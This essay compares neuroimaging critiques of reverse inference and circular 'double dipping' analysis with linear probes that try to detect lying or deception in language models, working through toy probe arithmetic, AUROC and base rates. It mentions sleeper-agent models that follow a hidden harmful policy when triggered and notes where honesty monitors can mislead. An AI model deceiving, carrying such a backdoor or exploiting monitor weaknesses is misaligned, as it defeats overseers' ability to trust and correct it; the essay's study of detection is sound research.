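# Circular analysis and decoding critiques in neuroimaging as a precedent for probing AI honesty

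## Brain decoders and AI probes

A brain decoder is a classifier that uses a recording of a person's brain activity to predict what they are seeing, doing or thinking. A probe is the same kind of classifier, trained on the numbers that an artificial neural network computes internally. Brain-imaging researchers have used decoders since the early 2000s, and some tried to detect lies with them. Since 2022, AI researchers have trained probes on language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, to try to tell when a model is lying or means to deceive.

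From 2006 onwards, brain imaging researchers argued about what such results prove. The argument concerned three errors: testing a result on the data used to select it, inferring a mental process from an active brain region, and assuming that the brain uses whatever information a classifier can extract from it. Researchers who probe language models for honesty now face the same questions.

### What a brain scanner records

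Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures neural activity indirectly, through changes in blood oxygen. When neurons in a patch of tissue work harder, they use more oxygen, but the body usually sends more extra blood than they need, so the blood there ends up richer in oxygen. The scanner can detect this change because blood that has given up its oxygen slightly disturbs a magnetic field. The resulting blood-oxygen-level-dependent (BOLD) signal trails the neural activity by a few seconds.

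The BOLD signal tracks neural activity less closely than the coloured maps suggest. Epp, Castrillón and colleagues (2025), in *BOLD signal changes can oppose oxygen metabolism across the human cortex*, measured oxygen consumption separately from the BOLD signal in 40 volunteers who did mental arithmetic and recalled personal events. In about 40% of the places where the BOLD signal changed significantly, oxygen consumption changed in the opposite direction.

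Those places are voxels, small blocks of the scanned volume a few millimetres on a side. The scanner records one number for each voxel at each moment, so one scan is a long list of numbers. Logothetis (2008), in *What we can do and what we cannot do with fMRI*, looked at the 300 most cited cognitive fMRI studies of the time, found an average voxel size of 55 cubic millimetres, and estimated that a block of that size holds 5.5 million neurons. In *Classification of Self-Driven Mental Tasks from Whole-Brain Activity Patterns*, researchers recorded up to 40,761 voxels per person every two seconds and gave their classifiers the whole list.

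Many studies use less than that. Researchers choose a set of voxels to analyze more closely, called a region of interest, based either on anatomy or on how the voxels responded in another measurement.

### How a decoder learns

Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017), in *Decoding the Brain*, explain the procedure with an imaginary experiment. In each of many trials, a person in the scanner looks at one of two striped patterns that tilt in different directions. The experimenters take part of the primary visual cortex as their region of interest. Each trial gives them one number per voxel, so with N voxels a trial is a point in N-dimensional space. They want to know whether a flat boundary can separate the points for one pattern from those for the other.

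A linear classifier supplies the boundary. In the notation of Mahmoudi, Takerkart and colleagues (2012), in *Multivoxel Pattern Analysis for fMRI Data*, it computes

f(x) = w·x + b = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

where x is the list of voxel values, w a list of weights (one per voxel) and b a constant. A positive result means one pattern, a negative result the other. Training consists of finding the w and b that put labelled examples on their correct sides. The support vector machine, a popular choice in brain imaging, picks the boundary that leaves the widest gap between the two groups.

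Success on the training examples proves very little, because with more voxels than trials, a flat boundary can almost always separate two groups perfectly, even if the labels are random. Researchers therefore test the classifier on held-out data, examples not used in training. Because scans are scarce, they usually do this by cross-validation. They split the data into several parts, train on all but one, test on the part left out, repeat until every part has been used as the test, and average the results.

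Scans taken close together in time resemble each other, so splitting them at random into training and test sets can leave near-copies of the test scans in the training set. One remedy is to hold out a whole run, meaning one continuous stretch of scanning. Mahmoudi and colleagues note that holding out single samples gives higher scores than holding out runs, but a higher score does not necessarily make it the better method. *Assessing and tuning brain decoders* (2016) recommends holding out full blocks of correlated data, and warns that even then cross-validated scores have a large uncertainty.

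To test whether a score beats chance, researchers can shuffle the labels many times, which breaks their link to the recorded activity, and see what scores result. If the real score is clearly higher than those, the property is decodable, meaning that some classifier can predict it above chance from the activity.

### From voxels to activations

Neuroscientists took these classifiers from machine learning. *MVPA-Light*, a paper on a software toolbox for brain decoding, traces their use on electrical recordings from the scalp back to at least the 1980s. It credits an fMRI study of faces and houses by Haxby and colleagues with making them popular, and dates their entry into the mainstream to the late 2000s. AI researchers later took the approach from neuroscience. In *Probing artificial neural networks*, Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky (2021) trace the idea of training a model to probe a system's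 internal representations to neuroscience studies from 2003 and 2005, and name several groups that brought it to artificial networks around 2016. According to Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, this work produced a rich catalogue of what a network's layers contain between 2016 and 2019. The properties were mostly linguistic at first, such as parts of speech, sentence length, and who did what to whom.

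A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers, often several thousand long. The list passes through a stack of layers. Each layer adds both information from other tokens and a transformation of what is already in the list. The running total, called the residual stream, goes on to the next layer, and the model uses the final total to predict the next token. The list at a given layer and token is an activation vector, h, and its entries are activations. Software can save all these activations while the model runs.

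A linear probe treats h as the decoder treats the voxels:

score = w·h + b

The researcher sets a threshold, often zero, and the probe flags any score above it. The formula is the same as a brain decoder's, with activations in place of voxels.

*Telling FIBS* (2026) describes how a current probe for falsehoods is trained. The language model stays frozen, so only w and b change. The researchers give each example a label y, +1 for a falsehood and −1 otherwise, and minimise the average of log(1 + e^(−y·score)). For a falsehood, this logarithm is about 0.05 when the score is 3 and about 3.05 when the score is −3, so confident mistakes influence the fit most. They fit one probe at each of six layers, from about a third to nine tenths of the way up the model.

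Researchers choose which layer and which tokens to use when training a probe. Some read the activations at the last token of a statement, while others train on nearly every token of the answer. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) compares eight earlier probes for truth, lies and deception. All eight are linear, and they differ mainly in their training data.

### A small honesty probe

That training data is usually a contrast dataset, which groups examples meant to differ in only one property, often in pairs. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) gives a typical pair. One prompt reads "Pretend you are an honest person making statements about the world", and the other asks the model to pretend to be a deceptive person. The same sentence about the blue whale follows both. Researchers label the activations from the first prompt honest and those from the second deceptive.

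To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose a model has only two activations per token. The table gives invented values for seven such pairs, three for training and four held out for testing.

| Statement | Role | Honest: activations | Honest: score | Deceptive: activations | Deceptive: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The blue whale is the largest mammal | training | (1, 2) | −3.5 | (3, 3) | 1.5 |
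| Paris is in France | training | (2, 3) | −0.5 | (4, 4) | 4.5 |
| Ice floats on water | training | (0, 4) | −3.5 | (2, 5) | 1.5 |
| Spiders have eight legs | test | (0, 2) | −5.5 | (3, 4) | 2.5 |
| Gold is a metal | test | (1, 3) | −2.5 | (4, 3) | 3.5 |
| Bees make honey | test | (2, 2) | −1.5 | (1, 5) | −0.5 |
| The Nile is in Africa | test | (3, 2) | 0.5 | (5, 2) | 4.5 |

The simplest way to find w is to subtract the average of the honest training vectors from the average of the deceptive ones. The three honest vectors average (1, 3) and the three deceptive ones (3, 4), so w = (2, 1). The constant b should make the score zero halfway between the two averages, at (2, 3.5). There w·h is 2×2 + 1×3.5 = 7.5, so b = −7.5. The probe's score is therefore twice the first activation plus the second, minus 7.5. It sorts all six training answers correctly, but that alone doesn't show that the probe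 works.

With the threshold at zero, the probe flags three of the four deceptive test answers and wrongly flags one of the four honest ones. It classifies six of the eight correctly, an accuracy of 75%.

Accuracy depends on the threshold and on the mix of honest and deceptive answers. If 95 answers in 100 are honest, a detector that never flags anything is 95% accurate. Researchers therefore often report the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of deceptive answers caught against the share of honest answers wrongly flagged as the threshold moves across the range of scores. The area under it equals the chance that a random deceptive answer scores above a random honest one. For example, four deceptive and four honest answers make 16 pairs. The deceptive answer about bees, at −0.5, scores above three of the honest answers but below the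 one about the Nile, at 0.5. The other three deceptive answers score above all four honest ones. The deceptive answer therefore scores higher in 15 of the 16 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.94.

The same probe therefore has an accuracy of 75% and an AUROC of 0.94, and a researcher who compared each deceptive answer only with its own honest twin would report that it ranked all four pairs correctly. All three figures are correct, but a monitor for a model in use has no honest twin for comparison, and it needs a threshold.

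An AUROC of 0.5 is chance. A value near zero means the detector ranks nearly every pair backwards, so reversing its sign would make it nearly perfect. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) cites values of 0.96 to 0.999 for probes trained on honest and deceptive instructions and tested on held-out strategic deception. The paper also describes truth probes that scored near zero at a model's final layer after training without deceptive contexts. Probes trained on a mixture that included deceptive contexts reached 1.000 at the same layer, so the information was present in the activations even though the first probes misread it.

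### What a good score leaves open

Even if a probe reaches an AUROC of 0.94 on held-out answers, four questions remain, and a good answer to one does not settle the others.

Selection bias can inflate a probe's score. Moving the toy probe's threshold from 0 to −1 raises its accuracy to seven out of eight, but if someone picked −1 after looking at those eight scores, the accuracy would partly reflect that choice rather than the probe's merit. Choosing among layers and token positions gives much more room for this bias. If forty probes guessed independently and at random on eight answers, there would be about a three in four chance that at least one of them got seven or more right. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* separates results that involve this kind of selection from those that don't. It chooses its best all-round probe using 50 samples set aside from each of three evaluation datasets.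 For a separate "oracle" figure, it runs every probe on a dataset and reports the best result.

We cannot tell from the scores alone which property the classifier tracks. In the toy pairs, the statement is identical on both sides, so its wording cannot distinguish them. But the direction w might follow an intention to mislead, the word "deceptive" in the prompt, or the playing of an unpleasant character, and the scores would look the same. Barez and colleagues describe a case where this problem arose in practice. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) studied "sleeper agent" models, which behave normally until a trigger appears and then follow a harmful hidden policy. They built a probe by the same subtraction of averages, using pairs as simple as a "yes" and a "no" to the question "Are you doing something dangerous?", and it detected triggered behaviour with an AUROC above 0.99. They explained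 that the trigger changes the activations so much that many directions would separate the two cases. The probe's success as a detector is therefore weak evidence that w stands for danger.

A probe can find a property in a model's activations even if the model doesn't use it. Activations can hold what Barez and colleagues call "leftover" information, which earlier layers computed and later layers never use. Ritchie and colleagues similarly object that a brain decoder can find information that plays no part in what a brain region does. To find out whether the model uses a property, a researcher has to change the activations and see whether the model's behaviour changes too.

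A probe's score may not justify a claim about honesty or intent. A model that plays a deceptive person and then says that bees make honey has not lied in any ordinary sense, although the dataset labels its answer deceptive. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* similarly notes that developers often call a probe a deception probe when its training data makes it, in effect, a lie detector. The base rate, or how often deception occurs, also matters. At a threshold of zero, the toy probe flags three quarters of deceptive answers and a quarter of honest ones. If 1% of answers are deceptive, then among 10,000 answers it flags 75 correctly and 2,475 wrongly, so a flag is right about 3% of the time.

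These four questions organize the history of both fields, although neither field took them up in order. In brain imaging, the dispute over inferring mental processes began in 2006, three years before the dispute over biased selection. The debate over probes began in 2018 with the question of how well a classifier scores when the network has learned nothing, and only later turned to honesty and intent.

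## Inferring a mental process from an active brain region, from 2006

In most fMRI experiments, researchers give volunteers a task that should involve a particular mental process, such as reading or feeling fear, and look for brain regions that become more active. By the early 2000s, many researchers were also reasoning in the opposite direction. When they found activity in a region that other studies had linked to a certain process, they concluded that the process must have occurred in their own volunteers.

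Russell Poldrack, a psychologist then at the University of California, Los Angeles, criticised this practice, called reverse inference, in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?* (2006). He saw an "epidemic" of it in fMRI papers, and admitted that his own papers did it too. In one study he cites, volunteers played an economic game in which they could punish players who cheated. The dorsal striatum, a region deep in the brain, became active when the punishment was effective, and the researchers inferred that punishing cheats is rewarding. Another group found more activity in the striatum of rats suckling pups than in that of rats on cocaine, and concluded that suckling was more rewarding.

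In November 2007 the practice reached a much larger audience through *This Is Your Brain on Politics*, a *New York Times* article in which Iacoboni, Freedman and colleagues (2007) described scanning 20 swing voters as they responded to the leading candidates for the 2008 presidential election. In a reply also titled *This is Your Brain on Politics*, Martha Farah picked out two of the article's deductions: that activity in the amygdala meant Mitt Romney made voters anxious, and that activity in the insula meant people who disliked John Edwards felt disgust.

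Three days later the newspaper printed a letter from 17 cognitive neuroscientists, including Poldrack, who reproduces it in the lecture slides *Inferring mental states from neuroimaging data*. The signatories objected that a brain region usually takes part in many mental states, so activity there cannot show which one is occurring. The amygdala, for instance, also responds to arousal and to positive emotions. They added that the study had apparently not been peer reviewed and that the article gave too little detail to evaluate it.

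In 2011 the same newspaper ran an article by Martin Lindstrom about 16 people who had heard and watched a ringing iPhone while being scanned. Their insulas became active, and Lindstrom concluded that they loved their phones, although activity in the same region had been interpreted as disgust in 2007. Poldrack replied in a letter, signed by 44 other neuroscientists, that the insula is active in as many as a third of all brain imaging studies.

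### An invalid argument can still be evidence

Reverse inference has this form: if process X is at work, area Z is active; area Z is active; therefore process X is at work. Logicians call this affirming the consequent, and it fails because something other than X may have activated Z. The argument would be valid if Z were active only when X was at work, but the letter writers denied that kind of one-to-one match.

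Poldrack still saw some value in inferring a mental process from brain activity, and he explained it with an example about rain. Suppose that it rains on 20% of days, 30% of days are cloudy, and it never rains without clouds. Seeing clouds then raises the probability of rain from 20% to 0.2/0.3, or 67%. When reviewers later began to dismiss papers for committing the "reverse inference fallacy", he objected. He wrote in *Is reverse inference a fallacy?* (2013) that he had never thought the inference wholly fallacious and had tried to find ways to measure its limited value.

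Bayes' theorem gives the measure. For a process X and activity in a region Z,

P(X | Z) = P(Z | X) P(X) / [P(Z | X) P(X) + P(Z | not X) P(not X)]

P(X) is the prior, the probability that the task involves the process before anyone looks at the scan. P(X | Z) is the posterior, the probability once we know that the region was active. The formula is easier to use with odds, meaning the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

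posterior odds = prior odds × P(Z | X) / P(Z | not X)

The last ratio, the Bayes factor, measures the region's selectivity, or how much more often the region is active when the process is present than when it is absent. A region that responds to nearly everything has a Bayes factor close to 1, so activity there barely changes the odds that the process is present.

### Broca's area and language

Poldrack tested the formula on the familiar belief that activity in Broca's area, in the left frontal lobe, shows that someone is using language. He used BrainMap, a database of published imaging results that held 3,222 experimental comparisons from 749 papers in September 2005. He drew a cube 20 mm wide around a point that an earlier study had found active during language tasks, and counted the comparisons that reported activity inside it.

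| | Language comparisons | Other comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Active in the cube | 166 | 199 |
| Not active in the cube | 703 | 2,154 |
| Total | 869 | 2,353 |

The cube was active in 166 of 869 language comparisons, or 19.1%, and in 199 of 2,353 others, or 8.5%. Dividing one rate by the other gives a Bayes factor of 2.26, which Poldrack rounds to 2.3. If language was as likely as not beforehand, the odds rise from 1 to 2.26, and the probability rises from 0.5 to 2.26/3.26 = 0.69. By a common convention, a Bayes factor between 1 and 3 is weak evidence, one between 3 and 10 is moderate, and anything above 10 is strong. (A flag from the toy honesty probe, which caught three quarters of deceptive answers and a quarter of honest ones, has a Bayes factor of 3.)

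A prior of 0.5 is also on the high side. As Poldrack notes, researchers tend to use reverse inference when the task does not directly manipulate the process, so the prior should usually be lower. With a prior of 10%, activity in the cube raises the probability of language only to 20%. If we instead use the share of language comparisons in the database, 27%, as the prior, the posterior is 166 out of 365, or 45%, so most of the comparisons that activated this part of "Broca's area" were not about language. Inactivity is even less informative. The cube was inactive in 81% of language comparisons and 92% of the others, so finding no activity there lowers the probability of language only from 50% to 47%.

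The size of the region matters too. Poldrack repeated the search with cubes of different widths around the same point. The table gives his Bayes factors and the posteriors that follow from priors of 50% and 10%.

| Width of cube | Bayes factor | Posterior from a 50% prior | Posterior from a 10% prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 mm | 4.5 | 82% | 33% |
| 12 mm | 2.4 | 71% | 21% |
| 20 mm | 2.3 | 69% | 20% |
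| 40 mm | 1.7 | 63% | 16% |

A larger cube includes more activity unrelated to language. The structure that researchers often equate with Broca's area has about the volume of a 28 mm cube, so its Bayes factor is probably around 2. The 4 mm cube has a higher Bayes factor, but there are limits to how small a region can be. Its volume is 64 cubic millimetres, hardly more than the average voxel in the studies that Logothetis surveyed. It also contains fewer reported activations than the larger cubes around it, which makes its Bayes factor less certain.

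Researchers cannot change how selective a region is, but they can raise the prior by choosing a task that probably involves the process, or by looking for other signs of it. Poldrack's example is a study by Greene and colleagues, who inferred from several active regions that personal moral dilemmas, such as whether to push someone to their death to save several others, engage emotion more than impersonal ones. People also took longer to call the personal acts appropriate than inappropriate, and the pattern reversed for impersonal dilemmas. Greene and colleagues took the delay as a sign of emotional conflict. Poldrack thought this strengthened their case to the extent that their reading of the response times was plausible. Inferring a process from behaviour is also a reverse inference, with the same weakness.

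### Comparing hypotheses instead

Richard Henson's companion paper, *Forward inference using functional neuroimaging* (2006), appeared in the same journal issue as Poldrack's article. Henson described a way to learn about the mind from scans without relying on a brain region being selective for a particular process. Suppose that two experimental conditions involve different processes according to one theory but not according to another. If the conditions produce qualitatively different patterns of activity, this supports the first theory, and it hardly matters which regions are involved.

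His example is recognition memory. Some psychologists think people recognise a word by a single quantity, the strength of the memory. Others think recollecting an occasion and finding something familiar are separate processes. Henson's group scanned volunteers as they judged whether they remembered seeing a word earlier or just knew that they had. A region in the posterior cingulate was more active for "remember" judgements, and one in the right frontal cortex for "know" judgements. Both regions were also more active for words judged either way than for new words, which makes it unlikely that one process was exciting one region while suppressing the other. The result therefore seemed to favour the view that there are two processes.

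A second experiment weakened that conclusion by showing that the right frontal region responded when people were unsure of their answers, whether the word was old or new. A single memory strength, plus extra checking of doubtful answers, could now explain the data. Forward inference avoids the problem of selectivity, but it can only choose among theories already proposed. It also assumes that a process stays in the same region across an experiment's conditions. It was no help in the voter study, where the goal was to name a feeling.

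Some philosophers thought that reverse inference could do this too if researchers asked a narrower question. Calzavarini and Cevolani review their proposals in *Abductive Reasoning in Cognitive Neuroscience*. Edouard Machery argued in 2014 that researchers should drop the prior and compare likelihoods, meaning how probable the activity is if process A is at work and how probable it is if process B is. In an invented example, a region is active in 60% of tasks that involve fear, 20% of tasks that involve boredom and 55% of all other tasks. Activity there is almost no help in judging whether a person is afraid, but if fear and boredom are the only candidates, it favours fear by three to one.

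This comparison helps, but only to a limited extent. It still favours fear if the person is neither afraid nor bored. The likelihood ratio also has to be combined with a prior to judge which state is more probable. If boredom was ten times as likely as fear before the scan, it is still more than three times as likely afterwards.

Florian Hutzler proposed a different restriction: calculating the probabilities within a single task. A region that is active in many kinds of experiments may still be a good sign of one process when people are doing a particular task, such as reading. Poldrack accepted the analysis. He and Anthony Wagner had made a similar case in 2004 in *What Can Neuroimaging Tell Us About the Mind?*, where they used activity in the prefrontal cortex as a marker of whether people were processing the sounds of words or their meanings. But he objected that researchers rarely use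 reverse inference this way, and almost always turn to it in tasks where they do not know what to expect. To meet Hutzler's standard, the voter study would have needed earlier scans of people looking at politicians, with separate evidence of who was anxious and who was calm.

### Neurosynth and the move to large databases

Poldrack had counted his comparisons for one region and one broad process. In 2011 he, Tal Yarkoni and three colleagues published *Large-scale automated synthesis of human functional neuroimaging data*, which introduced Neurosynth, software that automates the counting for the whole brain. Co-author Thomas Nichols explains the method in a talk on the paper. Neurosynth extracts the coordinates of each reported activation from the web versions of published articles. The original dataset had 3,489 articles from 17 journals and 100,953 coordinates. The software counts a voxel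 as active in an article if the article reports a coordinate within 10 mm of that voxel. It counts an article as a pain article if "pain" makes up more than one in a thousand of the article's words.

The software can use these counts to estimate how often pain articles report activity at a given voxel, and how likely an article is to be a pain article if it reports activity there. It can also combine the evidence from many voxels to guess which of two terms an article uses. Pain was the easiest term to tell from the others, while "attention" and "interference" were very hard to tell apart.

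With Neurosynth, researchers no longer had to rely on whichever earlier studies they remembered. *From Brain Maps to Cognitive Ontologies* (Poldrack and Yarkoni, 2015) gives the example of the anterior insula, which separate studies had linked to pain, empathy, working memory, speech sounds and noticing errors. When Chang and colleagues compared these processes in Neurosynth, they found that nearly every kind of task activates the region, but that its activity points most strongly to switching between tasks and holding back responses.

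Poldrack and colleagues reported in 2009 that a classifier trained on scans of individual people could tell which of eight tasks a new person was doing with more than 80% accuracy. By 2013 they could pick the right one of 26 task comparisons more than half the time. Random guesses would be right about 13% and 4% of the time, respectively, if the options were equally common. These are formal reverse inferences with a measured error rate, which the voter study never had. But the classifier always chose from a short list, whereas a voter's possible feelings about a candidate aren't limited to one. Poldrack and Yarkoni point out that choosing from a short list makes high accuracy much easier to reach.

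### The dispute over pain

In 2015 Matthew Lieberman and Naomi Eisenberger used the Neurosynth database to argue that the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, a region near the middle of the brain that many kinds of task activate, is selective for pain. They compared pain with three alternatives (executive processes, conflict and salience) at eight places in the region. Pain had the highest z-scores at all eight, and it also scored higher than the other terms in the database.

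Yarkoni, who had created Neurosynth, disagreed. According to Calzavarini and Cevolani, one of his objections was that the main comparison included only a few alternatives to pain, so pain might have been merely the best of several poor explanations. Another concerned the z-scores. A z-score measures how confident we can be that an association exists, not how large it is, so with enough articles even a slight association produces a high z-score. The relevant quantity is the posterior probability, which depends on the prior.

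Neurosynth sets the prior for every term to 0.5 by default, although only about 3.5% of the studies concern pain, compared with 16% for memory. If activity at a voxel has a Bayes factor of 3 for pain, the posterior is 75% with a prior of 0.5 but about 10% with a prior of 3.5%. Neither prior is right for a particular person in a scanner, since the 3.5% reflects how often researchers study pain, not how often people feel it. In *Still not selective*, Yarkoni also explains that the posterior maps show the probability that a study uses the word "pain", given activity at a voxel. He says we can conclude "almost nothing" about a person's pain from activity in this region.

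Calzavarini and Cevolani find this too pessimistic. They see the dispute as one about how to compare explanations, which neuroscientists had barely begun to discuss. Some rank hypotheses by posterior probability and others by Bayes factor, and the rankings can differ. A process that was very likely beforehand can keep the highest posterior even when the scan is slight evidence against it. Anyone who makes a claim like the one about pain therefore has to say which measure they are using and why, though the difference between the measures does not support that claim.

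### What a bigger database cannot fix

The quality of the underlying studies limits the estimates, as Neurosynth's *Frequently Asked Questions* acknowledges. The software cannot distinguish an increase in activity from a decrease, because it treats anything that looks like a coordinate as an activation. Researchers who expect the amygdala to be involved in emotion are also more likely to look for activity there and report it, and the database then counts their reports as evidence for the link. The developers renamed their "reverse inference" maps "association test" maps because the maps showed z-scores, not probabilities of a mental process.

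The labels are a deeper problem. BrainMap sorted studies of cognition into broad categories such as attention, language, memory and reasoning, and Neurosynth relies on the words that authors use. Neither records which mental processes took place in the volunteers. Poldrack and Yarkoni found more than 1,800 papers with the phrase "working memory task" in the title or abstract. The phrase implies that the task isolates working memory. But when such a task gets harder, some people may also start to feel bad about failing it, and a database would file the resulting activity under working memory. Adding more studies with the same label makes the estimate more precise without removing this error.

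As a remedy, Poldrack and Yarkoni propose a formal list of mental processes and of the tasks thought to measure them, which they call a cognitive ontology, and describe a project to build one, the Cognitive Atlas. This would make researchers' assumptions explicit and easier to test, but it would not make them true. When Koyejo and Poldrack trained classifiers to predict mental processes instead of tasks, people first had to annotate each task with the processes they thought it involved, so the classifiers could at best reproduce those judgements.

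These limits matter less when reverse inference is used only to generate hypotheses. In a 2011 paper quoted by Calzavarini and Cevolani, Poldrack called it a very useful strategy for this, especially when backed by real data. The two also describe a study by Pauli and colleagues, who searched Neurosynth for functions of the striatum, the region from the reward studies. Pauli's group found that one part of it was linked to working memory and arithmetic, which researchers had mostly attributed to the cortex. This link is a good reason to run an experiment, but weak evidence that someone with an active striatum is doing arithmetic.

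### What a sound reverse inference needs

In the voter study, showing that Mitt Romney made a particular voter anxious would first have required knowing how often the amygdala is active in anxious people who look at politicians, and how often it is active in people who look at politicians and are not anxious. Both rates must come from a comparable task, and the evidence of anxiety must come from outside the scan. People tend to forget the second rate. *Inferring Mental States from Brain Data* (2025), a paper on the ethics and law of such inferences, also uses anxiety to argue that a pattern found in people who report anxiety shows that someone is anxious only if the pattern is specific to anxiety.

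The group of people who are not anxious must include people in other states that could plausibly activate the region, such as excitement or liking. If it includes only bored people, comparing the rates can show at most that anxiety is a better explanation than boredom. The researchers should also choose the region and its boundaries in advance, because otherwise they could make up an explanation for whichever area turned out to be active.

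They would then need a defensible prior, perhaps based on what the voter says about Romney, and a Bayes factor large enough to support the conclusion. Raising the probability of anxiety to 90% takes a Bayes factor of 9 if the prior is 50%, and 81 if it is 10%. Poldrack's highest Bayes factor for Broca's area and language was 4.5, from a cube centred on a point already known to respond to language.

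## Selecting and testing on the same data, from 2009

Researchers who choose a brain region after looking at the scans risk giving a far-fetched explanation of it. If they also test the region on the same scans, they will usually overestimate the effect and may find one where none exists.

A scan contains tens of thousands of voxels, too many to study in detail, so researchers often search for voxels that respond more to one condition than to another, treat these as the region of interest, and then measure how the region responds. *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues, 2009) called using the same data for both steps "double dipping". According to the paper, double dipping distorts the result whenever the test is not independent of the selection under the null hypothesis, the assumption that there is no effect.

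A researcher can apply that condition by imagining an experiment repeated many times with no real effect. If the selected voxels score no higher on the later test, on average, than any others would, the test is independent of the selection, and reusing the data does not bias the result. Taking the amygdala from an anatomical atlas meets this condition, but picking voxels because they responded more to faces than to houses, and then testing the same data for that difference, does not.

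Suppose that none of 50,000 voxels truly prefers faces, but noise pushes one in a thousand over the selection threshold. In the same data, the roughly 50 voxels that pass will all show a clear preference for faces, because they were selected for it. In a second scan, their average preference would be close to zero. Real effects are also inflated, though to a lesser degree, because voxels are more likely to pass when noise happens to increase their measured preference.

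To see how common the error was, Kriegeskorte and colleagues examined all 134 fMRI papers that *Nature*, *Science*, *Nature Neuroscience*, *Neuron* and the *Journal of Neuroscience* published in 2008. They found at least one nonindependent analysis in 57 of them, and another 20 gave too little detail to tell. They did not conclude that the 57 papers were wrong, because a paper's main claim might not depend on the faulty analysis and they could not measure how large the distortions were. They suspected that the most common forms of the error were the mildest. But because the bias tends to make data look more like the hypothesis, they called circularity "the error that beautifies results" and worried that it gave papers an advantage with reviewers and editors.

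### Decoding random numbers

Their first demonstration used a real decoding experiment in which volunteers looked at pictures of objects and judged either whether each object was animate or whether it was pleasant. The experiment tested whether activity in the inferior temporal cortex, which responds to objects, carried information about the kind of object and about which judgement the person was making.

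The researchers used all the runs to select every voxel in which any two conditions differed at p < 0.001. They split the data only afterward, using odd runs for training and even runs for testing. Their classifier averaged the training scans for each condition and gave each test pattern the label of the average it resembled more, so guessing would be right half the time. It identified both the kind of object and the task with more than 90% accuracy. When they replaced the scans with random numbers and repeated the analysis, they got equivalent results.

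The split into odd and even runs looks like a proper safeguard, but it came too late. A voxel passes the selection if its average over all runs differs enough between two conditions. In random data, this usually means that noise happened to push the voxel the same way in both halves. The selection had therefore collected voxels whose odd and even runs agreed by luck, and a classifier trained on one half did well on the other. When the researchers kept the test runs out of the selection, the results changed:

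| Data | What the classifier predicted | Voxels selected on all runs | Voxels selected without the test runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real scans | Kind of object | Above 90% | About 75% |
| Real scans | Task | Above 90% | Chance |
| Random numbers | Either | Similarly high | Chance |

The information about objects was real, though the first analysis had inflated it, and the corrected figure agreed with an earlier study by Haxby and colleagues. The evidence for information about the task disappeared after the correction, and there was no way to tell from the first set of scores which result would hold up.

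Testing a classifier on its own training examples is a more obvious mistake than selecting voxels using all the data, and Kriegeskorte and colleagues knew of no case of it in their field. They argued that the two errors are fundamentally the same, because selection, like training, gives each voxel a weight, though only 1 or 0.

A classifier with enough weights can fit any set of labels on its training data. On a line, a cut-off can separate one red point from one blue point. In a plane, a straight line can separate three points however they are coloured, and in three dimensions a flat surface can do the same for four. More generally, a flat boundary can separate n points in n − 1 dimensions, whatever their colours, unless the points all lie in a flat space of fewer dimensions (three points on a line, for example, or four in a plane).

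With 100 scans of 100 voxels, the classifier has 101 numbers to set: the 100 weights in w and the constant b. Requiring w·x + b to equal +1 for every scan of one kind and −1 for every scan of the other gives 100 equations in 101 unknowns. These equations have a solution whatever the labels are, provided that the points don't line up, so the classifier can separate the scans perfectly. In the same way, a probe on 4,000 activations can perfectly separate up to 4,001 training examples.

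### A false difference in a real region

A second demonstration by Kriegeskorte and colleagues shows that stricter statistics during the selection are not enough. They simulated a scan of 30 by 30 by 20 voxels with four conditions, A to D. A block of 100 voxels in the middle was equally active in A and B and inactive in C and D. They added noise to the whole volume and smoothed it, as researchers do with real scans.

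They then searched for clusters of voxels that were more active in A than in D, using a method that keeps the chance of a false detection anywhere in the volume below 5%. The search found the right region. Next they averaged the activity of those voxels in the same data and compared A with B. The true difference was zero, so a test at the 5% level should have given a significant result in about 5 of 100 simulations. It gave 20 significant results. At the 1% level it gave 9, when about one was expected.

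The bias came from voxels at the edge of the region. If noise raised such a voxel's activity during A, the search was more likely to include it, but noise during B didn't affect selection. The measured activity of the selected voxels was therefore slightly too high in A. The distortion was smaller than in the decoding example, partly because the voxels had to form a connected cluster, which limited how closely the selection could fit the noise.

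### "Voodoo correlations"

Another paper, *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition* (Vul, Harris and colleagues, 2009), caused a much louder argument. It first circulated online as "Voodoo Correlations in Social Neuroscience". Vul, Harris and colleagues asked how so many studies could report correlations above 0.8 between brain activity and questionnaire scores. (A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship, and 1 means a perfect one.) In one study, Eisenberger, Lieberman and Williams had 13 people experience rejection in a game. The participants' reported distress had a correlation of 0.88 with activity in the anterior cingulate cortex, part of which Lieberman and Eisenberger later called selective for pain.

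Vul and colleagues thought such figures were too high for the instruments. If people's scores change when they take a questionnaire again, those scores can't track anything perfectly. The standard formula is

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of A × reliability of B)

where reliability is the correlation between repeated measurements of the same thing. They estimated it at 0.8 for questionnaires and 0.7 for voxels. Even a perfect relationship would then produce an observed correlation of only √0.56, or just under 0.75.

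They found 55 papers with correlations of this kind and wrote to the authors, who supplied details for 53. In 28 of those 53, the researchers had computed a correlation with the questionnaire score for each voxel, kept the voxels that passed a threshold, and reported the correlation in those voxels.

Vul and colleagues simulated this procedure with pure noise, using 10,000 voxels per experiment. With 10 people in each experiment, a correlation had to exceed about 0.7 to reach their threshold of p < 0.01, so every voxel that passed had at least that correlation, although the true value was zero. They also compared the temperature on Adak Island, Alaska, with the prices of 3,315 stocks over ten trading days and kept the best matches, which had a correlation of −0.87 with the temperature.

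The error can also create apparent differences between groups. A 2006 study by Takahashi and colleagues reported that activity in the insula had a correlation of 0.88 with jealousy in men but −0.03 in women. In another region, the correlation was 0.88 in women and −0.07 in men. But the researchers had chosen the spot in the insula for its correlation in men and the other region for its correlation in women, so random data could have given the same pattern.

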